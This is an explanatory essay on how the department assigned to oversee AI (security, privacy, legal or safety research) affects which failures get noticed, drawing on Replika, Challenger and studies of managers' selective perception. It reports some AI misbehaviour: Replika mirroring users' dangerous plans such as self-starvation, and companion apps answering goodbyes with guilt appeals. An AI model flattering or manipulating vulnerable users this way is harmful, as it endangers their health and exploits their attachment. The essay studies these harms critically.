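# How organizational silos shape which AI failure modes get noticed

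## What a department looks for when it reviews an AI system

An organizational silo is a department that shares little of its information, vocabulary or goals with the departments around it. Companies and governments that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often assign oversight of it to an existing department, such as security, privacy or legal. Each department has its own training, paperwork and idea of what counts as a failure. The question is whether the choice of department determines which AI failures people look for, report and act on, or whether the same failures would be missed whichever department was responsible.

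A function is a department with one professional task, such as security, law or safety research. It becomes a silo only if it stops sharing much with other functions, and many never do. A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system can go wrong, such as leaking data, discriminating between job applicants, or flattering a user in distress. A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, assigned to make a system fail in order to reveal its faults.

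AI safety means preventing harm that an AI system causes to people or the world, whether or not anyone intends it. AI security means protecting an AI system against attackers; governments also use the phrase for protecting the public against hostile or criminal uses of AI. Not everyone draws the line there. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintentional harm, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts malicious misuse as a safety matter too. Suppose a stranger talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. That is a security problem on the narrower definition and a safety problem on the wider one, and in a company with two separate teams the wording may settle who gets the report. (Britain's AI Safety Institute set off a public dispute over the same two words when it changed its name.)

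Security, privacy, legal and safety-research staff can all review the same product. The table lists each group's typical concerns, though real job descriptions overlap more than it shows.

| Function | Whom it protects | What it counts as a failure | Evidence it accepts | What makes it act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The system and the organization running it | An attacker steals data or takes control of the system | An attack that a second person can repeat | A high severity rating or a live attack |
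| Privacy | People whose data the system handles | Unlawful or excessive use of personal data | Data records, privacy notices, impact assessments | A complaint, a leak or a regulator's order |
| Legal | The organization, as its client | A breach of law or contract, or exposure to a claim | Statutes, contracts, court filings | A lawsuit, an investigation or a new law |
| Safety research | Users and the wider public | Harmful behaviour by the model, with or without an attacker | Test results across many conversations | A failure rate above an agreed limit |

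An impact assessment is a structured written review of the harm a system might do, which staff usually complete before anyone uses it. Security teams rely more on a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and what needs protecting. Their threat models tend to focus on attackers. One of Microsoft's guides for ranking machine-learning flaws builds on *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of both deliberate attacks and accidental failures, but the guide covers only the attacks. A second Microsoft guide rates the severity of flaws in AI systems by their security impact and leaves content-related issues to a separate assessment. These limits are reasonable, because a team with a queue of reports needs a rule for what to set aside, and another team may well review those issues. They become a problem if no other team does.

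### One companion chatbot, four reviews

Replika is a chatbot that the US company Luka sells as a companion. Subscribers can make it a friend, a mentor or a spouse. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that roughly half of users have a romantic relationship with it. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sorts Replika's harmful behaviour into 13 types. Harassment and violence accounted for 34.3% of the harmful instances, and breaches of relationship norms for 25.9%.

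A security team would first check whether an outsider could break in and read the companion app's stored intimate conversations, and whether a crafted message could make the app disclose one user's secrets to another. The team would not notice the app encouraging a user's plan to stop eating, because that involves no attack.

Privacy reviewers at a regulator, rather than at Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, caught its privacy failings. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*, a notice from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, summarises the final decision of April 2025. The authority fined Luka €5 million and found that, until the order, the company had identified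 no legal basis for its data processing, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had run no age checks, despite declaring that minors could not be users. The age checks bear directly on children's safety, but none of these findings would cover an adult who got dangerous advice from a lawfully run Replika.

For lawyers, the Italian order mattered because it exposed Luka to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue if it did not comply within 20 days. Legal departments also watch for claims by injured users. A wrongful-death suit in 2024 alleged that chatbots from Character.AI, a competing service, had reinforced a child's suicidal thoughts. Several US states then opened investigations, which identified potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI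 Bankruptcy* (2026). The company sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Legal triggers are strong, but in this case the claim came after a death, and the investigations that followed had to describe the harm in existing legal categories.

Safety researchers look most directly at the conversations. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or with a violent and misogynistic outlook. A clinical psychologist chose the character descriptions. Each simulated user first chatted with Replika about neutral subjects, to give the app some history, and then went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Of Replika's 1,674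 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% where users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval, so it often mirrored a dangerous plan where a friend might have objected. This is close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. The 15.2% is not a rate for ordinary use, since the scenarios were risky by design and a language model labelled the replies. The other three reviews would probably miss this mirroring of dangerous plans.

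One harm fits none of the four. After the Italian order, Luka added age checks and also removed erotic role play for users worldwide, without warning them. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". The removal fixed a problem on privacy and legal grounds, but it harmed users who were attached to their companions. De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums before the change with 9,721 after it. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems, identified using a word list, rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

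The numbers are small, people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most, and a before-and-after comparison cannot prove the cause. But the pattern has since appeared elsewhere. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes later work by De Freitas and colleagues on 54,861 posts, covering both Replika and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, in which the language of loss again increased after the update. It is unclear which of the four reviews would have flagged the Replika change in advance, since it involved no attacker and no new use of data, and the new version might well have scored better than the old one on a standard safety test. The clearest signal was commercial, with posts containing the word "refund" rising from 3 to 321.

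Harm that builds slowly is even harder to assign to a department. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. A test that stops after 15 turns cannot detect this, and a review of individual messages could miss it too, since each message could be unobjectionable on its own.

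### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

Having several reviewers helps little if what one of them knows is weakened by the time it reaches the others. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger disaster, outlined in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold could affect the O-rings, the rubber seals between booster segments, and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from the records that the managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them.

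Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but they did not all know how serious it was. Top administrators and the specialists on NASA's review panels depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis, so each review built on the conclusion of the one below it. The internal safety office relied on NASA for its funding and authority, could not run its own tests, and heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the divisions of an organization keep information from those who need it without anyone hiding it. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of her book for hospital staff, gets this slightly wrong by describing knowledge scattered among silos and secrecy within them. Structural secrecy could occur at an AI company with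 open files and friendly staff if the people who sign off a product have only the product team's assessment of the risk.

### Three points at which a harm can be missed

An organization can fail to prevent a harm because nobody looked for it, because someone found it but did not pass it on, or because people knew about it and accepted it. These cases look much the same from outside, because in each one the product ships and someone gets hurt. Telling them apart requires fairly specific evidence.

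If nobody looked for a harm, it will be absent from the test plans, review forms and threat models that staff wrote before release. Outsiders seldom see these documents. When the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, it had to ask companies what steps, "if any", they had taken to evaluate the safety of their products as companions.

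When a department fails to pass something on, it holds a dated test result, complaint or email that is missing from the decision-makers' papers or appears there in a milder form. When the decision-makers knew and went ahead, there should be minutes, a signed approval or a cost estimate that mentions the harm. Such records mostly come out through lawsuits, leaks and official investigations, so the evidence is strongest for the cases with the worst outcomes.

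Whether an organization noticed a problem can depend on whose knowledge counts. NASA's project groups knew about the O-ring erosion and accepted it, but the safety staff never learned how serious it was. There is less evidence about Replika. Its maker, Luka, let users who had joined before February 2023 restore their old companions from 24 March, so by then it knew that something had gone wrong. Forum posts cannot show whether anyone at Luka had foreseen users' grief in February, had raised the concern and been ignored, or had judged the grief cheaper than the fine.

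### Rival explanations

The argument that silos shape which AI failures get noticed relies on selective perception, the tendency to notice the parts of a situation that one's training or job makes familiar. Researchers have tested this tendency on managers since 1958. But a department can also miss a harm for reasons that have little to do with how the organization is divided.

Commercial pressure is the most obvious alternative to silos as an explanation for neglected harms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with guilt appeals or similar manipulation. These tactics increased engagement, so even a company with no internal divisions would have a motive to keep them. If money is the cause, the neglected harms should be the ones that are expensive to fix, and people in several departments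 should have known about them. Vaughan treats NASA's pressure to keep to its launch schedule as a separate cause from structural secrecy, and thinks the Challenger disaster needed both. The commercial explanation fits Replika less well, because Luka angered paying customers when it removed a feature from the app. Customer pressure explains why Luka restored the feature better than why it removed it.

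A company may also miss a harm because nobody has a way to measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI companions mixed, since some studies link heavy use to loneliness, others find that chatbots relieve it, and others find no measurable effect. It also cites a study in which models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Reorganizing a company would not help if its tests can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. This explanation is weaker if outsiders had a workable method at the time. They had one for the Replika update, when a word list and a public forum were enough to show the change in mood within weeks. A company has a much better excuse for missing a gradual loss of human companionship over a year.

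Finally, a harm may go unnoticed because no department is responsible for finding it. This problem is easy to confuse with a silo but needs a different fix. In a silo, someone has the relevant information or skill, but the boundary between departments keeps it from the person who needs it. When no one is responsible for finding a harm, it would go unexamined even if every department shared everything it knew. Users' grief after a software update seems to be a harm of this kind. More meetings between the lawyers and the security team would not have uncovered it unless someone at Luka had the task of asking how the change would affect people who used the product every day.

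## Do managers see only their own department's problems? Experiments since 1958

The claim that people notice mainly their own department's problems rests largely on one small study. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon had 23 middle managers read a detailed case about a steel company and name the problem that a new company president should deal with first. Six worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs. *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in a popular guide to decision making, reports the best-known result, that 83% of the sales managers put sales first, against 29% of the others.

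All the managers read the same case, so the sales managers had no facts that the others lacked, which rules out structural secrecy as an explanation. The question asked the managers to think as the president of the whole company, but most of the sales managers answered "sales".

### How thin the 1958 result is

The percentages come from very few people. Five of the six sales managers named sales, and so did five of the other 17.

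| | Named sales | Did not name sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Other managers | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of such a split arising by chance. Ten of the 23 managers named sales. If department made no difference, the six sales managers would be equivalent to any six picked at random from the 23. There are 100,947 ways to pick six, and 3,486 of them include at least five of the ten who named sales, a probability of about 3.5%. The two-sided test also counts outcomes at least as unlikely in the other direction, here the 1,716 groups that include none of the ten. This raises the probability to 5.2%, just over the 5% limit that researchers conventionally use.

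The one-sided figure is defensible, since the theory predicted that sales managers would favour sales. But if one sales manager had answered differently, the two figures would have been 13% and 16%, and the study would probably not have become famous. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the true rates that fit the data reasonably well, run from 36% to almost 100% for sales managers and from 10% to 56% for the rest, so the departmental effect could be very large or close to zero.

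The production managers' answers add some support, because they tended to see the main problem as one of production and organization, but there were only five of them, all from the same group of 23. Retellings also make the pattern neater than it was. *Perception*, a chapter from a management textbook, says each executive chose a problem that matched his or her own function, but one sales manager did not choose sales and five managers from other departments did.

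Nobody knows what the steel company's worst problem was, and a larger sample would not have solved that difficulty. If it was weak sales, the sales managers were the most perceptive participants. The question also combined noticing a problem with ranking it, so a sales manager who saw a serious personnel problem but ranked it second would have given the same answer as one who never saw it.

### Walsh's managers and the 1997 replication

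In 1988 James Walsh tested the idea again with better measures and a larger sample, 121 middle and upper managers attending an executive development programme. Dearborn and Simon had sorted managers by the department they worked in, whereas Walsh recorded each manager's entire work history. He also measured their belief structures (their organized ideas about how a business works) and used three measures of how they handled information in a loosely defined business problem. The theory was that years in one function give a manager certain beliefs, which direct attention towards some facts and away from others.

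The managers were much less narrow than the theory predicted. They emphasized their own functions but also considered others. *Perception* cites a chief financial officer who recognized the importance of manufacturing and an assistant marketing manager who recognized the importance of accounting and finance. At that point nobody knew for certain why the two studies disagreed. People whose employers send them on executive courses may think more broadly than most, or business education may have changed in 30 years.

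Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, systematically replicated both studies and traced the disagreement to differences in experimental procedure. Managers perceived a broader range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. The narrowness found in the 1958 study therefore probably came at least partly from asking managers for one problem.

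Beyer and colleagues still found links between functional experience and what managers perceived, but most were negative. Managers with more experience in an area tended to perceive certain problems less, which the researchers called "selective imperception". The difference matters when a company chooses a reviewer. Unlike a lawyer with selective perception, who catches legal risks that others miss, a lawyer with selective imperception may be no better than anyone else at catching them, and may also miss a different problem that a non-lawyer would have seen.

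Their replication also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism, because managers' belief structures did not account for the link between experience and perception. Experience did not seem to make managers overlook things by shaping their general ideas about business, at least as the researchers measured them. A company that wants its security staff to notice emotional harm to users may therefore need to do more than persuade them that such harm is important.

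### Executives outside the laboratory

Reading a case is an artificial task, so other researchers asked executives about their own companies. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as a Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, found that top executives' work experience in a particular function affected which changes they perceived in their organizations' effectiveness, but not which changes they perceived outside their organizations.

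The split may arise because top executives learn about outside events from much the same news, customers and competitors, whatever their background. How well the organization is doing its job is harder to observe, and a former accountant may judge it by different signs than a former engineer would. If so, an AI company's departments should differ little over whether a new law has passed or a rival has launched a product, and more over whether their own chatbot is working well. The chatbot question is closer to what product reviewers have to decide.

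A different line of research looked at executives' beliefs. Chattopadhyay, Glick and colleagues (1999), in *Determinants of executive beliefs*, set the influence of functional experience against the influence of colleagues, and the colleagues explained beliefs better. *Determinants of Executive Beliefs* describes these beliefs as "socially reproduced" through interaction among executives. A finance chief who spends years in meetings with engineers may come to think much as they do. (William Glick was a co-author of this paper, of the 1997 replication and of the 1995 field study, so the three do not come from entirely separate research groups.)

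Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience*, surveyed top managers of large diversified firms about how to run such companies. The answers fell into three broad sets of beliefs, none of which was associated with any of the career experiences the researchers considered. Their review of earlier work helps explain why the subject has stayed unsettled. An influential 1984 paper by Hambrick and Mason had encouraged researchers to use age, education and functional background as stand-ins for what executives think, because such facts are much easier to collect. The results were often inconsistent. For example, two studies in the 1980s tested whether chief executives from finance, accounting or law preferred to expand by buying other companies. Both used comparable samples of large firms, but only one found the link.

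Stimpert and Duhaime report two explanations for such contradictions. Functional background may be a poor measure of what a person has learned, or two executives with the same career may draw different lessons from it. If either is true, a person's department is a weak guide to what they will notice. But holding beliefs about diversification is very different from noticing a fault in a product, so their null result is weaker evidence here than Walsh's.

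### How a question can create a blind spot

Some of the apparent narrowness may come from the way researchers ask their questions. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, warn that researchers can themselves produce the errors they find in managers' perceptions. They distinguish questions about facts, such as a firm's sales in dollars, from questions that call for interpretation and questions that have no factual answer. Two managers may both know that their industry grew by 10% in a year, yet the one used to 3% growth may call it dynamic and the one used to 30% may call it static.

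Managers can also misunderstand researchers' terms. When Starbuck and Mezias asked executives to place their organizations on a scale from "organic" to "mechanistic", terms familiar to organizational researchers, one wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?" Only five of the 70 managers could match their business to the official industry codes that American researchers nearly always use. AI reviewers could easily have the same difficulty with words such as "harm", "safety" or "severity". If a security analyst gives a low severity rating to a chatbot that flatters distressed users, the analyst may mean only that no attacker is involved.

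Little evidence exists on whether managers' perceptions are accurate, either. Starbuck and Mezias searched several years of business research for studies comparing managers' perceptions with objective measures and found none. They already knew of two from the 1970s, one of 102 managers from 22 firms and the other of 51 division heads in one conglomerate. In both, managers' views of how stable their markets were had almost no correlation with how much those markets had varied. The original researchers doubted their own questionnaires, so the mismatch may reflect poor measures rather than managers' mistakes. A 1976 review of scores of studies found that members of the same firm disagreed strongly about what the firm was like, and that their views varied partly with their jobs and rank. Higher-ranking people generally took a more favourable view, which is a worry when senior staff sign off a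 product.

### What carries over to AI oversight

None of these studies observed a department at work. Most of the participants answered as individuals, and in the case experiments nothing happened to a steel company or its customers if they missed something. A real security or legal department has a budget, a set of duties and a backlog, and its staff may get into trouble for missing one kind of problem but not another. These pressures could make a department act on a much narrower range of problems than its members notice. For example, a security analyst who uses Microsoft's severity guide can notice that a chatbot encourages self-starvation and still find no rating that covers it. A department can also catch more kinds of problems than its members would alone, if colleagues with different backgrounds check one another's work.

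The evidence is mainly relevant to harms that nobody looks for. Everyone in the 1958 study read the same case, so the study cannot show how a warning gets lost between departments. It also did not examine managers who know of a harm and accept it because fixing it would cost too much.

Much of the later research also concerns people's past careers, whereas a company deciding who should oversee AI is choosing their current jobs. A former salesperson who now runs a factory, for example, is responsible for production. If past careers have little effect on what executives notice, a privacy lawyer who joins a safety team won't necessarily keep focusing on privacy. But that wouldn't show that the same lawyer would look beyond privacy while still working in the privacy office, with its forms and targets. The 1958 study is closer to testing the effect of a current job, but it is also the weakest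 statistically.

If executives pick up beliefs from the people they meet, silos may narrow a department's view because its members talk mostly to one another, whatever their training. Moving one safety researcher into a large security department might then change the researcher more than the department. But the executives in the 1999 study worked at the top of their organizations, where people from different functions usually meet often. Junior reviewers may have much less contact with other departments, so the finding may not apply to them in the same way.

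Looking for specialists' blind spots can obscure their advantages. Walsh's later review, *Managerial and Organizational Cognition*, acknowledges that organized knowledge helps people process information and make decisions, but also notes growing concern that it limits what they understand. A security engineer can spot a way into a database that a psychologist would miss. The case against giving security sole oversight of AI depends on what security staff miss and whether anyone else is looking for it.

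The 1997 replication suggests that simply asking reviewers for more problems could help. A lawyer filling in a form with one box for "the main risk" may write down a legal risk and stop. The same lawyer might give a wider answer if asked for ten ways the product could hurt someone, including ways that involve no attacker and break no law. Instructions may matter as much for red teams. But a longer list can still leave out the harm that matters, and somebody has to act on the list.

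The textbook remedy for selective perception is to collect other people's opinions. Starbuck and Mezias cite several studies in which the average of many people's estimates was quite accurate although almost every individual was wrong. Averaging works for a quantity, such as the size of a market, but works badly for finding faults, because a harm that one reviewer in five notices disappears from an average score. A company would do better to keep every reviewer's full list and investigate the items that only one person named.

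A more direct test would give security, privacy, legal and safety-research staff the same chatbot with the same planted faults, including flattery and a data leak. Half of each group would name the worst fault and the other half would list ten. If the departments disagreed about the worst fault but produced similar lists of ten, a company could probably fix much of the problem by rewriting its review forms. If security staff still missed the flattery and safety researchers missed the data leak when asked for ten, the company would need reviewers from more than one department.

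## Privacy and legal offices as overseers of AI in companies

Many companies have already put lawyers or privacy staff in charge of AI. The most detailed figures come from IAPP, the main professional association for privacy staff, which surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. According to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which IAPP published with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, the privacy office had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organizations, and legal and compliance in another 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. No respondent named human resources, although it is probably the department most likely to know whether a hiring test works.

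IAPP's respondents are not a cross-section of companies. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* says the 2023 survey went to the association's "global membership", and *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes the same approach for 2025. The 2024 survey belongs to the same annual series. A company whose security team runs AI oversight may employ no IAPP members, so nobody there would have answered.

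MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 24 Responsible AI* (2026), a bank's research note, reproduces a chart from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field. Information security, which includes privacy and fraud, leads with 21%. Risk and compliance has 19%, and legal, listed separately, has 6%. These answers look much more like the previous set when similar departments are added together, although lawyers' role appears much smaller when legal is counted alone.

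| Departments with primary responsibility | *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | MUFG |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 27% | 21% |
| Legal, compliance, ethics, audit and risk | At least 32% | 30% |
| IT, data and engineering | At least 27% | 21% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | Very few | 17% |

By either count, lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers lead AI oversight in about three in ten organizations. The share for privacy alone is much less certain, because only the privacy association's survey reports it separately.

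The department that leads AI governance affects who hears about problems. The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reports to the general counsel in 56% of organizations where legal and compliance leads, 34% of those where privacy leads, and 4% of the 24 where security leads. In 29% of those 24, that employee reports to the chief information security officer. If a hiring tool rejects good candidates, the problem might therefore reach top management as a legal question in one company and have no obvious route upwards in another.

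The 2024 survey also contains some evidence against silos. Only 15% of respondents named a siloed AI governance team among their challenges, though people inside a silo are badly placed to notice it. More than half expected the privacy office to take on additional AI work, with similar figures for legal, security and IT. LaLonde (2026) says in *Digital governance in 2026* that the silos between these fields have "effectively collapsed", but the claim appears in an invitation to take part in the 2026 survey.

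*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* favours privacy or ethics and compliance as the lead department, because respondents whose companies had chosen one of these were more confident of complying with the EU's AI Act (67% for privacy and 74% for ethics and compliance, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT leads). This is weak evidence that such departments catch more failures, because respondents were rating their own employers and a company can comply with a law while using a model that works badly. The companies that choose ethics and compliance are also much larger than average (43,460 employees compared with 24,565) and can probably afford more reviewers.

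In IAPP's 2026 survey, nearly 600 people each chose three risks from a list of 22, and IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) gives the ten most popular. None concerns a model that measures the wrong thing or makes more mistakes about one group than another. The nearest is a general item about AI making bad outcomes more likely or worse, with 23%. In IAPP's *Navigate* (2025), privacy and data protection came first with 58%, but it is not in the 2026 top ten. Privacy staff are unlikely to have lost interest in privacy within a year, so the options had probably changed. The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal, as it did in Beyer and colleagues' experiments.

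### How privacy offices inherited AI

Privacy offices already had much of what AI oversight seemed to require. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, obliges companies to keep records of how they use personal data and to assess risky uses in advance. Many AI systems use personal data, so a privacy office could start a list of AI systems from its list of databases. It also had a form that product teams were used to completing, and adding a few AI questions to it was easier than inventing a new process.

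IBM built a system to track privacy impact assessments and manage GDPR compliance. Its Chief Privacy Office extended the system to AI and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. At the payments company Mastercard, privacy and data-strategy staff who had worked together on GDPR formed a single AI governance programme in 2022. In 2018, the legal and data protection department at Randstad, an international recruitment firm, was the first in the company to spot the legal implications of machine learning, and it brought in IT. After Randstad's chief technology officer left, the work moved gradually from IT towards privacy and compliance.

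The companies supplied these accounts themselves, so the accounts probably leave out arguments and mistakes. Even so, none of them describes a company comparing its departments to see which was best at finding faults in a model. The job of overseeing AI went to people who had raised the issue early or ran a suitable process.

Privacy teams were already busy. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found that 80% of privacy functions had taken on additional responsibilities. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, later surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier.

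A small team can bring in expertise it lacks. Mastercard's core team consults specialists according to the risks it identifies, such as an intellectual-property lawyer for a copyright problem. This arrangement is sensible, but someone has to recognize a risk before the team can consult the right specialist.

### A hiring model goes through an impact assessment

Suppose a company wants software to score job applications and reject the lowest-scoring ones. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The requirement specifically covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the company would almost certainly have to do an assessment.

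The company first describes the processing and its purpose. A reviewer would ask where the applications come from, who supplies the software, how long the company keeps rejected applications and who can see the scores. These questions could reveal that the supplier plans to train its other products on applicants' data. But the stated purpose will probably be something like "identifying suitable candidates", and the reviewer may not ask for evidence that applicants with high scores are suitable.

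Next, the company has to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. A reviewer may strike out photographs, dates of birth or social media posts. The reviewer should also ask whether the score is valid, meaning that it predicts how well people do the job, since a score that predicts nothing can hardly be necessary for choosing staff. A hurried reviewer could consider only whether each piece of data is necessary, delete a few and accept the score.

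The third part covers risks to applicants. Leaks, unlawful use of health information and rejections that no human has looked at are fairly easy to spot from a description of the system. Discrimination is also one of these risks, but finding it usually requires testing the model. A reviewer who has only the supplier's documents can do little more than write that bias is possible.

Finally, the company lists its safeguards, which might include encryption, deletion dates, a notice to applicants and a recruiter who can overturn a rejection. If the risk remains high despite these, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

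Amazon's recruiting tool could have passed much of a privacy review. In an article for IAPP, Kavishwar and Moras write that Amazon trained the tool on past hiring data that favoured men, and that it penalized CVs containing words such as "women's". A company can collect CVs lawfully, store them securely and delete them on time, and still build a tool like this. Anyone who checked the tool against recruiters' past choices might have found it accurate, because it had learned from those choices.

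Unequal error rates can be even harder to see. For example, 600 men and 400 women might apply, and 30% of each group could do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Able to do the job | 180 | 120 |
| Able, but rejected by the model | 36 (20%) | 48 (40%) |
| Unable, but passed by the model | 42 (10%) | 28 (10%) |
| All who pass | 186 (31%) | 100 (25%) |

The model is right about 846 of the 1,000 applicants, so a form with one box for accuracy would show 84.6%. But it rejects capable women twice as often as capable men, which becomes clear only from the errors among capable applicants. Comparing overall pass rates might not reveal the problem, because the women's rate is 81% of the men's, and US regulators' traditional rule of thumb is to treat a figure below 80% as a sign of discrimination.

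No real company has this table, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. It could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, or hire some low-scoring applicants and track their performance. It would also need to know applicants' sex, which a privacy reviewer may have removed from the data as unnecessary. So a reviewer may fail to find unequal errors because the measurements are missing, as well as because of their training.

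Unequal errors may also go unnoticed because of the way companies divide the work. Kavishwar and Moras advise privacy teams to own the risk assessments for AI projects, to find "privacy and compliance risks". They discuss hiring bias under reputational risks. Their task lists for privacy, security and governance teams do not include measuring a model's errors, although governance teams are supposed to keep evaluating "ethical implications". A company that followed the lists literally might have nobody looking for unequal errors.

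### Is the law narrow, or only the practice?

A defender of Article 35 would object that this describes a badly done assessment. The article refers to risks to "rights and freedoms", and the GDPR's recitals (its explanatory introduction) list discrimination as a possible harm. The recital on profiling also calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted "rights and freedoms" as mainly concerning privacy and data protection, but also other fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. On this view, a company whose reviewers ignore unequal error rates needs better reviews, but may not need a new law or a different department.

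The objection is mostly right, at least for hiring, where discrimination is plainly a matter of rights. But the law's wording makes a narrow review easy to defend. The sentence that mentions rights and freedoms defines the assessment as one of the impact on "the protection of personal data". The assessment's four required parts do not expressly include testing the model, and recitals help interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

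Poor validity gives weaker grounds for a legal objection than discrimination does. A hiring score that is no better than a lottery treats every group alike, so apart from the necessity requirement it is hard to say which right it infringes, even though good applicants lose jobs because of it.

The AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk and, as ISACA notes, provides for risk management and data governance reviews. A company that relied only on its GDPR form could therefore miss the Act's requirements as well as faults in the model.

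### What product teams say about reviews

For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (2024), Lee, Gao and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 companies who had done privacy work on consumer AI products. The most common roles were researcher, software engineer and designer. Nineteen participants cited compliance with regulation or policy as a key reason for their privacy work, while nine mentioned business interests and five mentioned a personal wish to build responsible AI.

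The developers mostly described familiar privacy harms. Fourteen mentioned leaks or other security failures, ten mentioned the identification of individuals, and only two mentioned reusing data for a new purpose. None discussed attacks that reconstruct personal data from a trained model. The researchers had recruited people with privacy experience, so other developers may well know less. They also chose not to prompt participants with examples, so some may have been aware of threats they did not mention.

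A department may not notice failures in its own area, and sending a fault to the correct department does not help much if its tools were made before that kind of fault existed. Data reconstruction is a privacy problem, so a privacy office should be the right place for it, but the training, checklists and code-checking tools that participants used were generally not designed for AI.

Reviewers also depended on the people whose work they reviewed. Eleven participants consulted privacy or legal experts when they thought they needed to, so they had to recognize a problem before asking about it. NASA's review panels relied similarly on its project groups before the Challenger launch. Five participants did not consider privacy in their own work because another team was responsible for it. A data scientist working on recommendation systems said privacy seldom came up because most new work derived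 from earlier work of the same type. A hiring model that its supplier retrains every few months could go without a second review for the same reason.

Companies often had no compulsory review for fairness. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams find racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. Its privacy team already had a ten-question impact assessment that every product team had to complete before a launch. The data scientist won the privacy team's support and added fairness questions to the form, so nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them. People from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness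 too.

In this case, a privacy office widened the range of harms that a company looked for. Its form had the authority that the fairness checklists lacked. But the office did not ask about racial bias until a data scientist from outside the office supplied the questions. A company without such a person might have kept asking only about privacy.

Three other participants used similar tactics, and some had doubts about them. The data scientist thought the arrangement might not last, and wanted senior managers to give fairness its own resources. He or she also wanted more attention to the trade-offs between fairness and privacy. A product director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed about a job-matching tool described such a trade-off. The company protected customers who had not used the tool for some time by deleting their data, but this removed historical data that the company could have used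 as a baseline.

The check that would expose the hiring model's unequal errors took place outside the privacy process. In Deng and colleagues' study, a product manager used regular team meetings for joint evaluations, where engineers and product staff examined the model's false positives and false negatives in their own applications. The manager also gave models a fairness-related score out of ten, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Another product manager warned that such numbers leave out much of what fairness involves.

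Both studies used small groups of volunteers, so neither can show how common its findings are. No one in Deng and colleagues' sample had a job title in privacy or law, so the description of the privacy office comes from people outside it. The researchers also did not inspect completed assessments or test the products, so we don't know whether the added fairness questions changed any models.

### Whether compliance turns into paperwork

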